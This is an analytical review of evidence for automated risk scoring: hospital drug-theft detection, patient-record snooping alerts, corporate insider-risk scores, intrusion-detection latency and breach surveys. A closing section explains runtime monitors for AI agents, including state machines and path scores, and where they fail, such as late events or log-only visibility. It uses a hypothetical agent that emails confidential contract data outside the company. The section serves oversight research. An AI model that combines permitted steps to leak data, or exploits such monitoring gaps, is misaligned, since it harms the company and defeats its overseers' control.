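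The researchers list ten features that they tested as signs of theft. Two cover drugs given late and drugs wasted more than four hours after withdrawal. Five concern quantity, including a dose with no record that anyone gave it, a full dose thrown away, and waste from several doses recorded at once. The other three are handoffs between staff, drugs given in the wrong order, and the wrong drug on the chart. Honest staff also do all of these things on a bad shift. None of the ten features obviously needs data from the time clock or the wholesaler, so the list doesn't show how much those two sources added.

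### Training without confirmed thefts

A bank can train its model on payments that customers later dispute, but hospitals have very few confirmed thefts to learn from. Knight and colleagues therefore asked experienced investigators to rank the warning signs, and used the rankings to label movements of medication as high or low risk. The model scored well, but the researchers recognised that this was largely because it had learned to reproduce the investigators' rankings.

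They then replaced the survey with a rule of thumb that labelled movements in the 98th percentile, in effect the riskiest-looking 2%, as high-risk. They do not say how they ranked the movements, and they call the cut-off a reasonable first choice that they intended to revisit. They trained the model on 60% of the movements and tested it on the other 40%. They also used cross-validation, which repeats the training with different parts of the data held back, and gave the model extra copies of the rare high-risk examples.

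On the initial sample, the model reached 96.3% accuracy, 96.6% sensitivity (recall) and 95.9% specificity, the share of low-risk movements it left unflagged. These figures measure agreement with the heuristic, so a model could score perfectly and still be poor at finding thieves if the heuristic mostly picks out untidy record-keeping. Politico's *Drugs stolen from hospitals remains a stubborn problem* nonetheless reports the result as more than 96% accuracy in flagging transactions "indicating a high risk of theft".

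Roughly half the test examples must have been high-risk, because overall accuracy (96.3%) is an average of sensitivity (96.6%) and specificity (95.9%), weighted by the shares of high-risk and low-risk examples. In ordinary data, only 2% would be high-risk. Out of 100,000 ordinary movements, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag about 1,930 of the 2,000 high-risk ones and wrongly flag about 4,020 of the rest. Its precision would be about a third, measured against the heuristic rather than against theft.

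### Replaying 22 known thefts

The study's test on real cases is more persuasive. Three of the four health systems listed a total of 22 nurses they had already caught by older methods: daily discrepancy reports, monthly cabinet reports of unusual use, and colleagues noticing that someone seemed impaired. The model had not trained on these cases, and the researchers running the test did not know which clinicians were on the lists.

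The researchers loaded 8 to 24 months of old records into Flowlytics, a program sold by the software company Invistics. The data contained 27.9 million movements by 20,796 nurses, pharmacy staff and anaesthesia staff. The program scored every movement as if the data had arrived day by day. For each of the 22 nurses, the researchers then compared the date of the first high-risk flag with the date the hospital began investigating.

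The first flag came earlier in every case. The lead time ranged from 7 to 579 days, with a mean of 160 and a median of 74. Five nurses at one Piedmont Healthcare hospital in Georgia raised the mean, with lead times of 291 to 579 days. The other 17 cases have a mean of about 73 days. At one health system, the researchers had only the month of each event, so its lead times could be off by several weeks.

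The comparison is also valid only if an investigator would have acted on the first flag immediately. The hospital's date is when an investigation began, while the software's date is when one high-risk movement appeared among a great many others.

More seriously, Knight and colleagues don't give the date on which each nurse began to steal, so nobody can calculate detection latency. A flag raised before the nurse had stolen anything would be a false alarm, but it would count here as an especially early detection. One nurse's first flag came at 12:36 a.m. on the first day of the data. Knight and colleagues note that the first flag in six of the 22 cases fell at the start of the available records, and they suggest that earlier data might have produced an even longer lead. It might have, but the same pattern would appear if the software eventually flagged nearly everyone.

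### Would random flags have done as well?

Knight and colleagues did not measure specificity on the historical data, which they list as a limitation. They reported when the software first flagged the 22 thieves, but not when or how often it flagged the other 20,774 clinicians.

A program that ignored the data and flagged 2% of movements at random would also "detect" all 22 nurses, usually within weeks of the start of the data. The average clinician in the study made about 1,340 movements. The chance that such a clinician gets through n movements without a flag is 0.98ⁿ, so half would have a flag by their 35th movement, and the chance of avoiding one for all 1,340 is practically nil. The average wait for a flag is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 movements, which take between nine days and four weeks if the 1,340 are spread over 8 to 24 months.

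The 2% is an assumption, since the study doesn't report how many movements the software flagged in the replay. If the model performed as it had on the initial sample, it would have flagged nearly 6%. Random flagging at that rate would take an average of only 17 movements to produce a flag.

At Piedmont, the time from the start of the data to the hospital's own discovery averaged 527 days. If all nine nurses worked there throughout and handled drugs at the average rate, random flags would have given a mean lead time of more than 500 days, compared with the model's 288. A longer lead time therefore does not prove that a model is better, because a program can achieve one by flagging indiscriminately.

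The individual dates at Piedmont suggest that the model was more selective. The table lists the nine nurses in the order the software flagged them.

| Piedmont case | Days from start of data to first flag | Lead time in days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 25 |
| 4 | 8 | 216 |
| 7 | 16 | 519 |
| 1 | 20 | 291 |
| 3 | 67 | 422 |
| 9 | 132 | 579 |
| 5 | 409 | 469 |
| 6 | 663 | 29 |
| 8 | 835 | 43 |

Four nurses got their first flag within three weeks, as random flagging would predict. But the nurses in cases 6 and 8 went about two years without a flag, and the software then flagged them about a month before the hospital caught them. If they had been handling drugs there all along, random flags at 2% could hardly explain that. Perhaps the model correctly didn't flag their normal work, then flagged them when that work changed. Or they may have joined the hospital shortly before their first flag. Their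 leads of 29 and 43 days are more convincing than the 519-day lead in case 7, because the first flag in that case appeared only 16 days into the data.

The random program is also too simple because real flags cluster on certain people. A nurse who habitually records waste late might collect dozens in a month, while a careful colleague goes a year without any. If most honest nurses rarely got flags, an early flag on a thief would be much better evidence than the calculation implies. Workloads also vary, and some of the 20,796 clinicians probably handled very few drugs. The calculation therefore shows only that a first flag on each thief, however early, cannot establish that the model was better than chance. The model may still have been better.

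The researchers could have settled much of this with the data they had. For each thief, they could have counted how many honest nurses with similar workloads on the same ward got a flag at least as early. They could also have ranked all the staff by total risk each month and checked how high the thieves ranked.

Even then, specificity would be difficult to measure, because some of the supposedly honest nurses were probably stealing. *Time and Motion Analysis of Controlled Substance Disposals*, a letter about anaesthetists' work at a San Francisco hospital, gives an estimated prevalence of theft of 1% to 8% and adds that cases are underreported. The letter does not break that range down by profession, but even at 1%, about 208 of the clinicians in the replay would have been thieves, more than nine times the number known. An investigator following up a flag on an apparently innocent nurse might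 find a real theft.

Knight and colleagues planned a further study at the same hospitals to search for unknown thefts, measure false positives and reduce the number of flags. It does not seem to have been published. They mention that early analysis helped two of the health systems identify several thefts, but don't say exactly how many, or how many leads were false.

### What investigators gained

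The software in these hospitals flagged suspected thefts, and an investigator examined each one before anyone faced consequences. Knight and colleagues consider this review necessary to protect innocent staff. Investigators also recorded whether each flag was right, which gave the company new training data, but only on movements the software had flagged.

Before the software, investigators compared a clinician's cabinet records with patients' charts by hand, which the hospitals said took 4 to 20 hours. Users of the software said the comparison now took 10 to 30 minutes. Nobody appears to have timed the work or checked whether the shorter audits were as thorough. The estimates also exclude the interviews that investigators still have to conduct afterwards.

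The time saving is plausible, though, because computers are good at joining two sets of records. It comes from the combined database, so it would remain if the hospital switched off the risk score. At 20 minutes per audit, an investigator could check all 2,859 Piedmont clinicians in the study once a year in about 950 hours, roughly half a full-time job. By hand, at 12 hours per audit, the same work would take more than 34,000 hours. A hospital that believed the users' figures could therefore audit everyone and depend much less on the score.

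A hospital would have trouble reading every flag. With 2% of movements flagged, Piedmont's data would have produced roughly 200 flags a day in a hospital with 357 beds. The *Diversion Trends Report* (2025), from the rival vendor Bluesight, found that three quarters of respondents worked in facilities with full-time staff for monitoring diversion, most commonly one or two people. A team that small would have to look at patterns across many flags, and Flowlytics offers heat maps and comparisons with colleagues for this.

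After the study, the hospitals switched to automated daily data feeds, and Knight and colleagues describe the result as "near real time". The data still arrive in batches, but a delay of up to a day hardly matters if a theft goes on for months.

Two of the six authors worked for Invistics, three worked for the participating hospitals and one worked for another firm. Knight was the chief executive of Invistics. Politico reports that the US National Institute on Drug Abuse gave more than $2.1 million in grants for the system between 2017 and 2019. The company still had an interest in the outcome, despite the public money and the hospital co-authors. But the study includes the dates for every case, without which readers couldn't question the lead times.

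### A theft that the software missed

Flowlytics became part of Sentri7, a hospital software suite from the Dutch company Wolters Kluwer, in June 2023. Erlanger Baroness, a large hospital in Tennessee, was using Flowlytics in March 2025, when a nurse anaesthetist there began stealing fentanyl left over from operations. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* reconstructed the case from a state nursing board's order. The nurse stole the drug once or twice a week at first, and daily by June. At the end of that month, colleagues noticed that he was slurring his words and struggling to stay awake. He failed a drug test and the hospital fired him.

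When the hospital audited his records for those four months, it found about five occasions when drugs were missing and Sentri7 had raised no flag. The audit also found other mismatches between withdrawals and waste that the system should have caught. These signs were fairly obvious, since missing quantities and irregular wasting are among the features that Knight and colleagues had listed.

Nobody has established why the software failed. According to the nursing board's order, it was in an "initial learning phase" at Erlanger. A Wolters Kluwer executive, speaking generally, said the software has no such phase because the company trains it on nine to twelve months of a new hospital's past data. One outside expert suspected the hospital had used it wrongly. Jacob Smith, a pharmacist in charge of drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, offered another explanation. In his experience, such software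 works well in emergency rooms and intensive care but less well in operating theatres, where staff dispense and record drugs differently.

Smith's explanation fits a gap in the 2022 study. The replay included 712 anaesthesia staff, but all 22 known thieves were nursing staff, and the researchers left anaesthesia to later work. The software's perfect record on known cases therefore gave hospitals little reason to expect the same in an operating theatre. The Erlanger case can't show how often the software misses a theft, and nobody can count the misses because, as CBS News points out, hospitals have no duty to report them.

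Later research has not filled the gap. Liu, Grothusen and Falk (2024), in *Perioperative Opioid Usage Monitoring and Waste*, repeated the 2022 results and wrote that further research must show whether monitoring reduces theft. *User Experiences of Electronic Controlled Substance Surveillance Among Health Care Professionals* surveyed staff at a Finnish hospital that had replaced paper drug records with an electronic system. The survey measured whether staff liked the system but not how many thefts the system found.

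### How software scores access to patient records

Record snooping leaves a simpler trail than drug theft because the hospital's system logs the user, the patient and the time whenever an employee opens a patient's record. But it is hard to tell whether the employee had a good reason. A nurse may legitimately open the chart of a patient on another ward, and a receptionist may open hundreds of charts a day.

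Some methods look for a reason for each access. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, connected the log to other hospital data and searched for links between the employee and the patient, such as an appointment. Their explanations covered more than 94% of accesses, but the list of unexplained accesses is still long. If a hospital logs 100,000 accesses a day and the software explains 94% of them, an auditor has 6,000 left, most of them probably innocent but unexplained because of gaps in the data.

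Other methods compare employees with one another. One measures how far a user's access pattern departs from that of colleagues who open similar records. Another, collaborative filtering, works much like a shop's product recommendations. It learns which employees tend to open which patients' records, predicts how likely each new pairing is, and gives unlikely pairings a high risk score. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) notes that an early version used past data from a single site and left out useful context, including the time of day. Without that context, a hospital could easily mistake a nurse covering an unfamiliar ward at night for a snooper.

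Evidence on accuracy is limited here too. According to the same work, early research lacked validated measures and concentrated on single providers. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* combined a review of methods with a simulation, which helps compare algorithms but gives little indication of how many real employees a hospital would wrongly accuse.

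Hospitals often don't examine every alert. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) describes the usual process, in which detection tools alert an administrator in real time but auditors check only some of the alerts at the end of an audit cycle. An employee whose access was flagged in the first week may hear nothing for months, and may keep looking at records in the meantime.

### A warning the same night

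*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial of faster responses to snooping at a large academic medical centre. The trial followed 444 employees whom the centre's monitoring system flagged between 1 January and 31 July 2018. None belonged to the team treating the patient whose record they had opened, and none had permission to open it. The researchers randomly selected 219 of them to receive an email on the night of the access. It told them that the system had identified an access with no known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no notice until the trial ended.

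By the end of July, 4 of the 219 employees warned by email (2%) had committed another violation, compared with 90 of the 225 who were not warned (40%). The unwarned group committed 326 further violations, an average of more than three per repeat offender. Jiang and colleagues estimated that the email was 95% effective.

The trial does not test whether the monitoring system's flags were correct. The researchers report that all the accesses later proved to be violations, with neither a work reason nor the patient's consent. They don't say whether the system also flagged innocent accesses. A hospital with a less precise system would send the same accusation to staff who had done nothing wrong, and the trial can't show how those staff would react. An email is at least a mild consequence and far easier to withdraw than a dismissal.

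It also compares a prompt warning with no warning, so it doesn't show how much the speed mattered. In the unwarned group, 27% of repeat violations came within ten days of the employee's first violation, so an email sent ten days late would have missed those but arrived before the other 73%. If the later email worked as well as the prompt one, a hospital could have a person check the flag first and keep much of the benefit. However, each extra day would also give the employee more time to open the patient's record again.

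In the unwarned group, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as before, as did all four in the warned group. Most repeat offenders seem to have been returning to one person's record. The email clearly stopped most of this, but only 13 repeat violations in the unwarned group and none in the warned group involved new patients, so the trial provides much weaker evidence about whether the email discourages snooping in general.

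The report of the trial describes it as "nonrandomized" but also states that the employees were selected randomly, without explaining how. One sentence in the methods describes an unrelated comparison of Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which presumably comes from another paper. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The difference between 2% and 40% is too large for a slightly uneven selection to explain, but it comes from a single hospital, and no later trial seems to have replicated it.

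The same monitoring system that flagged the first violation also counted the repeats. The email told employees that somebody was watching the log, and those who stayed away from the record afterwards may have been deterred, as the hospital hoped. But an employee who used a colleague's log-in the next time, or asked a friend on the patient's ward to look, would also have counted as a success.

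## Insider-risk scores in company networks and claims of faster response

Companies log what their staff do on the network, much as hospitals log who opens a patient's record. They do this to detect insider risk, the harm that employees and contractors can do, deliberately or by accident, with access the company gave them. A salesman may copy the customer list before he joins a competitor, or an accountant may send the payroll file to the wrong address. Locking an office worker's account rarely endangers anyone, so companies can more readily than hospitals let software act before a person reviews the case.

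In *AI-Driven IRM*, Koli, Kalra and colleagues (2025) claim that their insider-risk scoring system cut false positives by 59% and response times by 47%. All five authors work for Vectoredge, the company behind the system. The system collects log-ins, file access, device activity and actions in programs such as SharePoint and Teams, then applies a points score, a neural network and fixed policy rules to this data. The evidence for each of these three methods is different.

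### A score built from points

The points score, PRISM, resembles the one in Polish job centres, because the designers decided beforehand how much each fact should count. Koli and colleagues work through the case of a junior employee who moves five files in SharePoint:

- five file moves at 4 points each: 20
- an unknown network address: 5
- activity outside business hours: 5
- a device that doesn't meet company rules: 5

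The total is 35. A multiplier of 1.1 for staff with few privileges raises it to 38.5, and dividing by an assumed maximum of 100 gives a score of 0.385. This is above the typical alert threshold of 0.3, so the security team would investigate.

For simplicity, the example gives every factor the same weight. With those weights, the employee could raise an alert without any of the three suspicious circumstances. If she moved seven files at noon, at her desk, on a company laptop, she would score 7 × 4 × 1.1 = 30.8 points, or 0.308, which is enough for an alert. A real installation could choose lower weights, but a score that adds points for every routine action will flag busy people.

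Administrators get a multiplier between 0.5 and 0.9, so the 35 points in the example would become 17.5 to 31.5, which is below the alert line for most of that range. This presumably spares them constant alerts about their ordinary work, but they could also steal the most.

### A score built from reconstruction errors

The second score comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to copy its input. It squeezes the record of a user's activity into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them. The squeeze forces the network to rely on regularities in its training data, for example that people who work at night usually do so from a known laptop. It therefore copies ordinary activity well and odd activity badly. The difference between the record and the copy is the reconstruction error, which engineers often calculate as a sum of squared differences:

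error = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

Here each x is a feature of the original record and each x̂ is the network's copy of it. A record might have three features on a scale from 0 to 1: the number of files moved, work outside business hours and an unknown device. If the network reproduces an ordinary session of (0.2, 0, 0) as (0.25, 0.05, 0), the error is 0.005. If it reproduces a night-time session of (0.9, 1, 1) as (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the error is 1.81. The system rescales the errors to between 0 and 1 and uses them as risk scores.

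Such a score measures how unusual an action is, which is only loosely related to whether it breaks a rule. An accountant who works late at the end of the financial year looks unusual but breaks no rule. An employee who has copied a few customer files every Friday for years may look normal, because the network's training data included that copying. Koli and colleagues trained their network on both normal and risky activity, which could make this worse, since a network trained on many thefts learns to reproduce records of them, so thefts look less unusual. They also describe PRISM's scores as labels for the training, but an ordinary autoencoder uses no labels, and they don't explain how theirs does.

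An analyst who disagrees with a score can move it with a slider. The system then calculates

final score = AI score + α × (analyst's score − AI score)

where α sets how much the analyst's opinion counts. If the network gives 0.7, the analyst chooses 0.2 and α is 0.5, the final score is 0.45, still above the alert line. With α at 1, the analyst's score simply replaces the network's. Koli and colleagues don't give the value they used. Once enough corrections have accumulated, the system retrains the network and gives them priority over the original training data.

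### The analysts' contribution

The reported error rates show when the improvement happened.

| | False positive rate | Detection rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM points | 42% | 65% | 18% |
| Autoencoder at the start | 42% | 65% | 18% |
| After one round of corrections | 30% | not given | 15% |
| After two rounds | 17% | 85% | 12% |

At first, the neural network performed exactly as PRISM's points score did, perhaps because it had learned to imitate PRISM or because the researchers used PRISM's results as its starting values. The reported improvement depended on corrections by analysts. Over a 60-day test, they adjusted 12% of the network's scores, and false positives fell from 42% to 17% as the network learned from the changes.

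Koli and colleagues did not test whether the same corrections would have improved PRISM. The neural network received only about 300 training examples in the first three weeks, few enough for a person to read. If many of them concerned people tidying their folders, the company could have lowered the points for a file move instead of using a neural network.

The test may also favour the corrected network, because experts and the system's administrator labelled the test data while the network was learning the administrator's preferences. As with the hospital model that learned its investigators' rankings, part of the gain may reflect agreement with the people who supplied the labels. If they habitually excused one kind of theft, the network would learn not to flag it, and its measured accuracy would rise.

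The detection and miss rates can't both be right, because every real violation is either detected or missed, so the two must add up to 100%. They add up to 83% for PRISM and 97% for the final network. The reported detection rates show a rise from 65% to 85%, but the miss rates imply a rise only from 82% to 88%, which would eliminate most of the claimed 30% improvement. "Detection rate" may instead mean precision, and "false positive rate" the share of flags that were wrong, but those two should also add up to 100%, and they come to 107% for PRISM and 102% for the final network.

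Even the best figure, 17%, would produce too many wrong flags if it is a false positive rate in the usual sense. If 5,000 employees each had one scored session a day, and five of those sessions were real violations, the system would raise about 850 wrong flags a day and about four correct ones. Koli and colleagues don't define what they counted. They also combined real activity with the CERT dataset, a set of artificial company logs from Carnegie Mellon University, without saying which of the two the error rates describe.

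### Seventy-eight violations and 52 automatic actions

The automatic actions came from policy rules, such as a limit on downloads or a ban on sharing confidential files outside the company, and not from either score. In a month of testing, these rules flagged 78 violations that Koli and colleagues call critical.

| Kind of violation | Found | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 22 | 15 privileges revoked |
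| Data handling | 31 | 20 restrictions on file access |
| Unusual file deletions | 15 | 10 users flagged |
| Devices that break company rules | 10 | 7 devices disconnected |

Flagging a user has no consequence by itself, but the other 42 of the 52 actions took something away from the user. Koli and colleagues don't report how many actions were wrong, whether anyone checked the 78 cases afterwards, or how quickly innocent employees got access back. The 17% false positive rate is for the neural network's scores, so it doesn't show how many actions were wrong. Some of the rules could easily catch honest staff. For example, a salesman who logs in on his first trip to Brazil would trigger the rule for log-ins from a new region.

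The fixed rules can revoke access without human review, but the learned score only triggers an alert to an analyst when a user's cumulative risk passes the threshold. A language model adds a recommendation to the alert but cannot act on it.

### The 47% cut in response time

Koli and colleagues report that resolving an incident took an average of 45 minutes with manual investigation and 24 minutes with their system, a 47% reduction. They do not report the number of incidents, the dates or how much the times varied. They had no comparison group, such as a second team that continued without the software, and they give no evidence that the two sets of incidents were equally difficult.

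That last omission matters because software that raises more alerts can lower the average handling time without making the team faster. Suppose a team handles 100 incidents a month at 45 minutes each. New software sends it the same 100 incidents plus 111 trivial alerts that take five minutes each to dismiss. The average drops to 24 minutes, but each incident still takes 45, and the team's monthly workload rises from 75 hours to 84.

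If the time saving is real, scoring may not be the cause. Koli and colleagues credit automatic rules, sorting alerts by urgency, classifying sensitive files and a workflow that gathers evidence beforehand. As in the hospitals, most of the saving could come from having the records in one place.

A saving of 21 minutes is also small compared with how long insiders go unnoticed. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, organisations took an average of 194 days to identify a breach by a malicious insider and another 66 to contain it. Koli and colleagues don't report detection latency. They claim responses within 300 milliseconds, even at 100,000 log entries a second, but this is the time the system takes to answer a query.

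### Milliseconds that were counts of records

A published delay may be a count of records rather than a time. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (Youssef, 2025) proposed a detector for attacks on computer networks that updates its estimate with every new record. In August 2026, after an audit of the code, Youssef added a correction stating that the figures reported as latency in milliseconds were the number of records between the start of an attack and the first alert. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (Youssef, 2026) adds that the evaluation code never reads a clock.

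A delay counted in records can't be converted into milliseconds at a fixed rate. Youssef's 2026 tests include two recordings of 500,000 records each. The recording of an attack that floods a network with traffic covers about four minutes, and the recording of spam covers 27 days. At the average rates, a delay of 100 records would last about 48 milliseconds in the first and nearly eight minutes in the second.

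The order of the records also affects the results. Researchers often build a test stream by mixing recordings from different days, as Youssef did in earlier work. In the 2026 paper, Youssef ordered the same 1.6 million records in two ways and used the last 15% of each ordering as the test set. The resulting sets shared only a third of their records. Attacks made up 68% of one and 25% of the other, and the ranking of two detectors reversed between the two test sets. The reversal disappeared when Youssef compared the detectors only on the records in both sets, so the choice of test records had caused it.

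The detector itself also performed poorly in the audit. With the records in their original order, it scored a random attack above a random innocent record only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The final score is the larger of two component scores. One component alone would have reached 83%, but the other tended to score innocent records above attacks and often set the final score.

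The 2025 paper has a further problem in its alert threshold. Youssef assumed that a false alarm costs one minute of an analyst's time, that a missed attack costs ten minutes of downtime and that 1% of events are attacks. The cost rule for card payments would put the threshold at 1/11, or about 0.09. Youssef instead printed

T = (1 × 0.99) ÷ (1 × 0.99 + 10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

The 0.01 is the prior, the probability of an attack before anyone has looked at the event. But the paper compares T with the probability of an attack given all the evidence, which already includes the prior. The formula therefore counts the rarity of attacks twice. If an event has a 50% chance of being an attack, the expected loss is half a minute with an alert and five minutes without one, yet the detector would not raise an alert.

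The formula suits a score calculated as if attacks and innocent events were equally common. In 2026, Youssef still wrongly describes it as the right rule for any calibrated probability, but also points out that the score in the code is not a calibrated probability. Neither threshold therefore guarantees the lowest cost for this detector.

### From a decision to a closed network port

Measured times also depend on which event ends the measurement. *Federated Stream-Processing and Latency-Gated Response for Cross-Sector Threat Detection and Collaborative Containment* (Mohale, 2026) describes a prototype that looks for attacks on several organisations at once and isolates the affected equipment. Mohale tested it on simulated networks for a hospital group, a power company and an air transport database, and reported two sets of times.

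| Step | Software alone | With network and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Filter incoming events | 0.12 s | 1 s |
| Process the stream | 0.15 s | 3 s |
| Write the evidence to a database | 0.84 s | 4 s |
| Send the alert | 0.09 s | 1 s |
| Isolate the equipment | 0.80 s | 6 s |
| Total | 2 s | 15 s |

The software can issue a command to isolate a machine in under a second, but network switches typically need four to eight seconds to apply the new settings and confirm them. The system also waits three seconds for events from different sites to arrive. Some figures in the second column may be estimates, since all of them are whole numbers of seconds. The comparison is still useful because a seller who quoted only the first column would leave out most of the delay.

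The prototype uses fixed rules and no learned score. One rule matches more than five failed log-ins followed, within 15 minutes, by a command to industrial equipment under the same identity. An attacker could guess passwords for most of that time before the rule matches. The 15 seconds presumably start with the final event in the pattern, so they add to the detection latency.

If one organisation's data arrive late, the system can act on the data it has and revise the alert afterwards. In a test, Mohale cut off the power company's records for eight minutes, and the delay for the other two organisations stayed at about 1.5 seconds. A payment card system also decides without waiting for late events, but a wrong decision there stops one purchase, whereas this system could disconnect part of a hospital before the missing records arrive. A safety check sends high-impact cases to a person. Mohale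 tested the system's speed and capacity but did not measure how often it isolates the wrong machine.

A second prototype does use learned scores. In *AIRO*, Deb, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of four kinds of attack on industrial networks. They report about half a second from an event's arrival to a decision. That excludes the time the network needs to carry out the decision, which took six of Mohale's 15 seconds. They also tested under a light load, replaying artificial data from files at about one event every 0.3 seconds for each kind of attack, or some 13 events a second in total, while Mohale's prototype handled up to 500,000 a second.

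AIRO only records events that score below 0.45 and refers those between 0.45 and 0.55 to an analyst. Above 0.55 it raises an alert and slows down repeat sources, and from 0.80 it can block an address, lock an account or isolate a device without review. Deb and colleagues require stronger evidence before the system isolates important equipment, and they prefer actions that an operator can undo.

For three kinds of attack, precision and recall were around 90% or better. For phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords, precision was 66% and recall 64% on data in which half the cases were phishing. If only 1% were, precision would be around 2%. Deb and colleagues therefore say that phishing scores should serve as warnings and not block anything on their own. They don't give separate error rates for scores above 0.80, so readers can't tell how often an automatic block would be wrong.

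### What the industry figures measure

IBM's annual survey of data breaches is a common source for the claim that AI speeds up security work. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, interviews staff at organisations that have had a breach, and IBM, which sells security products, funds and analyses the research. The 2025 edition covered 600 organisations. Those that used AI and automation extensively in security identified and contained breaches 80 days faster than those that used none, and their breaches cost $1.9 million less.

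The gap was smaller in the 2026 edition, which covered 602 organisations. The law firm Alston & Bird puts it at about 65 days and $1.93 million. Across all organisations, the average time to identify and contain a breach rose from 241 days to 247 (183 to identify it and 64 to contain it), according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The six-day rise may mean little, since the survey recruits different organisations each year.

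Neither gap measures the effect of AI, because organisations with more automation may also have better controls in general, as with ACFE's fraud figures. IBM acknowledges that the sample isn't scientific, that it leans towards organisations with mature security and that factors it didn't analyse could explain the results. The survey also excludes attacks that automation stopped before they became breaches, and breaches that nobody discovered.

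Even a real effect of "AI and automation" wouldn't be an effect of risk scoring specifically, because the category covers prevention, detection, investigation and response. It can include a script that resets stolen passwords as well as a model that scores log-ins. IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that half of the breached organisations had deployed AI agents to search for threats, respond to them or contain them, which makes the effect of scores even harder to isolate.

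Results from India suggest that the time taken to find a breach and the time taken to stop it should be measured separately. In IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026), extensive users identified breaches in 175 days on average, compared with 236 for non-users. But extensive users then took 81 days to contain them, six days longer than non-users. If India made up 9% of the sample, as it did in 2025, only about 17 organisations were extensive users, so the six-day difference could easily be due to chance. Even so, the figures do not support the claim that automation speeds up the response once an organisation knows about a breach.

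Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a much shorter time to detection. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins for its clients. In its 2025 cases, the median dwell time (how long an intruder goes undetected) was 14 days. IBM's 183 days is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise substantially. If nine intrusions went undetected for 14 days and a tenth for 1,700, the median would be 14 days and the mean about 183. The two companies also study different incidents, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

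Mandiant's median had been 11 days the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to more long-running intrusions among its cases, so it doesn't necessarily mean that defenders got slower. Intruders in these cases often hid in equipment at the edge of the network that keeps no standard logs, so a risk score would have had little data to use. Mandiant also counts insiders among the people who work hardest to stay unnoticed for long periods.

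None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison. A company could run one by randomly assigning incoming alerts to get a risk score, automatic access restrictions, both, or neither. All four groups would use the same joined records, so that any difference came from the score or the restrictions. The company would also have to plant test incidents with known correct outcomes and count the mistakes, because analysts can shorten resolution times by dismissing alerts unread.

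## Scoring the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model completes a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, such as searching files, running code and sending email. Companies give agents accounts and permissions much as they do employees, so agents create a similar insider risk. But an agent can take thousands of steps on a single task, and it may take different steps when given the same task again.

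### Two permitted steps that make a violation

Suppose a company asks an agent to write a quarterly report for an outside consultant. The agent reads the public price list and a confidential file of customer contracts, then emails the consultant a summary of what it found. It is allowed to read the contracts, which it needs for other work, and to email consultants. But the company doesn't allow information from the contracts to be sent outside the company, so the two permitted steps together result in a violation.

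*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains why the usual safeguards miss this. Access control lists the kinds of action each agent may take, normally without regard to what the agent did earlier, so it would allow both steps. A filter on outgoing email might catch an account number but not a paraphrase of a contract. An instruction never to send confidential data makes the violation less likely, but it can't stop an agent that misreads or ignores it.

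### A rule that remembers

A finite-state machine is a rule that keeps track of earlier events. It is always in one of a few states, and each event can move it to another. For the report-writing agent, the machine could start in a state called "clean". Accessing a confidential file moves it to "exposed", and a manager's approval then moves it to "cleared". An external email counts as a violation only in the "exposed" state. The machine needs to store only its current state, so it can process each event quickly.

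Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose state machines as part of a monitoring framework they developed at the bank Barclays. In their example, a bank transfer needs a manager's approval. The transfer command moves the machine from "idle" to "pending approval", and the machine reports a violation if no manager approves within 60 seconds. It can't report one earlier because the approval might still come. This delay does no harm if the bank holds the money in the meantime, but if the money leaves at once, even fast software will flag the transfer a minute too late.

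MI9 waits a set time for delayed events so that it can put them in order. Wang and colleagues say that events arriving after that wait can cause missed violations but never false alarms, which their own example seems to contradict. If a manager approved the transfer after 50 seconds but the record of the approval arrived long after the deadline, the machine would flag a properly approved transfer.

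MI9 has four levels of response, so a false flag need not shut the agent down. It can monitor the agent more closely, stop it from making new plans, take away some of its tools, or move it to an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effect. Wang and colleagues prefer these to an abrupt stop, which could leave a trading agent's positions half finished and the bank exposed to losses.

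MI9 reportedly detected 99.8% of violations in 1,033 invented scenarios but blocked only 58% of attempts. The reported "false positive rate" is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of innocent actions flagged. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the monitoring logs and judged the results, so the figures come from a simulation and are weak evidence of how the state machines would perform on real agents.

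### Scoring the path so far

Kaptein and colleagues score each action before the agent carries it out. A policy, in their terms, is a function of four inputs: the agent's identity, its path (the steps it has already taken), the action it proposes to take next, and facts that the monitoring system has gathered from all the company's agents. The result is a number from 0 to 1, which is meant to be the probability that the action would break the policy. For confidential data, they suggest

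score = highest sensitivity read so far ÷ highest possible sensitivity

if the next action sends data outside the company, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the company rates data from 0 to 4 and the contracts are at level 3. The state machine and the path score would then develop as follows:

| Proposed step | Permitted by itself? | State after the step | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public price list | Yes | Clean | 0 |
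| Read the contracts | Yes | Exposed | 0 |
| Write the summary | Yes | Exposed | 0 |
| Email the consultant | Yes | Violation | 0.75 |

If the agent had skipped the contracts, the same email would have scored 0. Depending on how the score compares with the thresholds, the system lets the action through, pauses for advice or human approval, or blocks it and ends the task. The system can prevent a violation only if every action must pass through it first. A company that uses somebody else's agents may get only a log of completed steps, and can then flag the email but not stop it.

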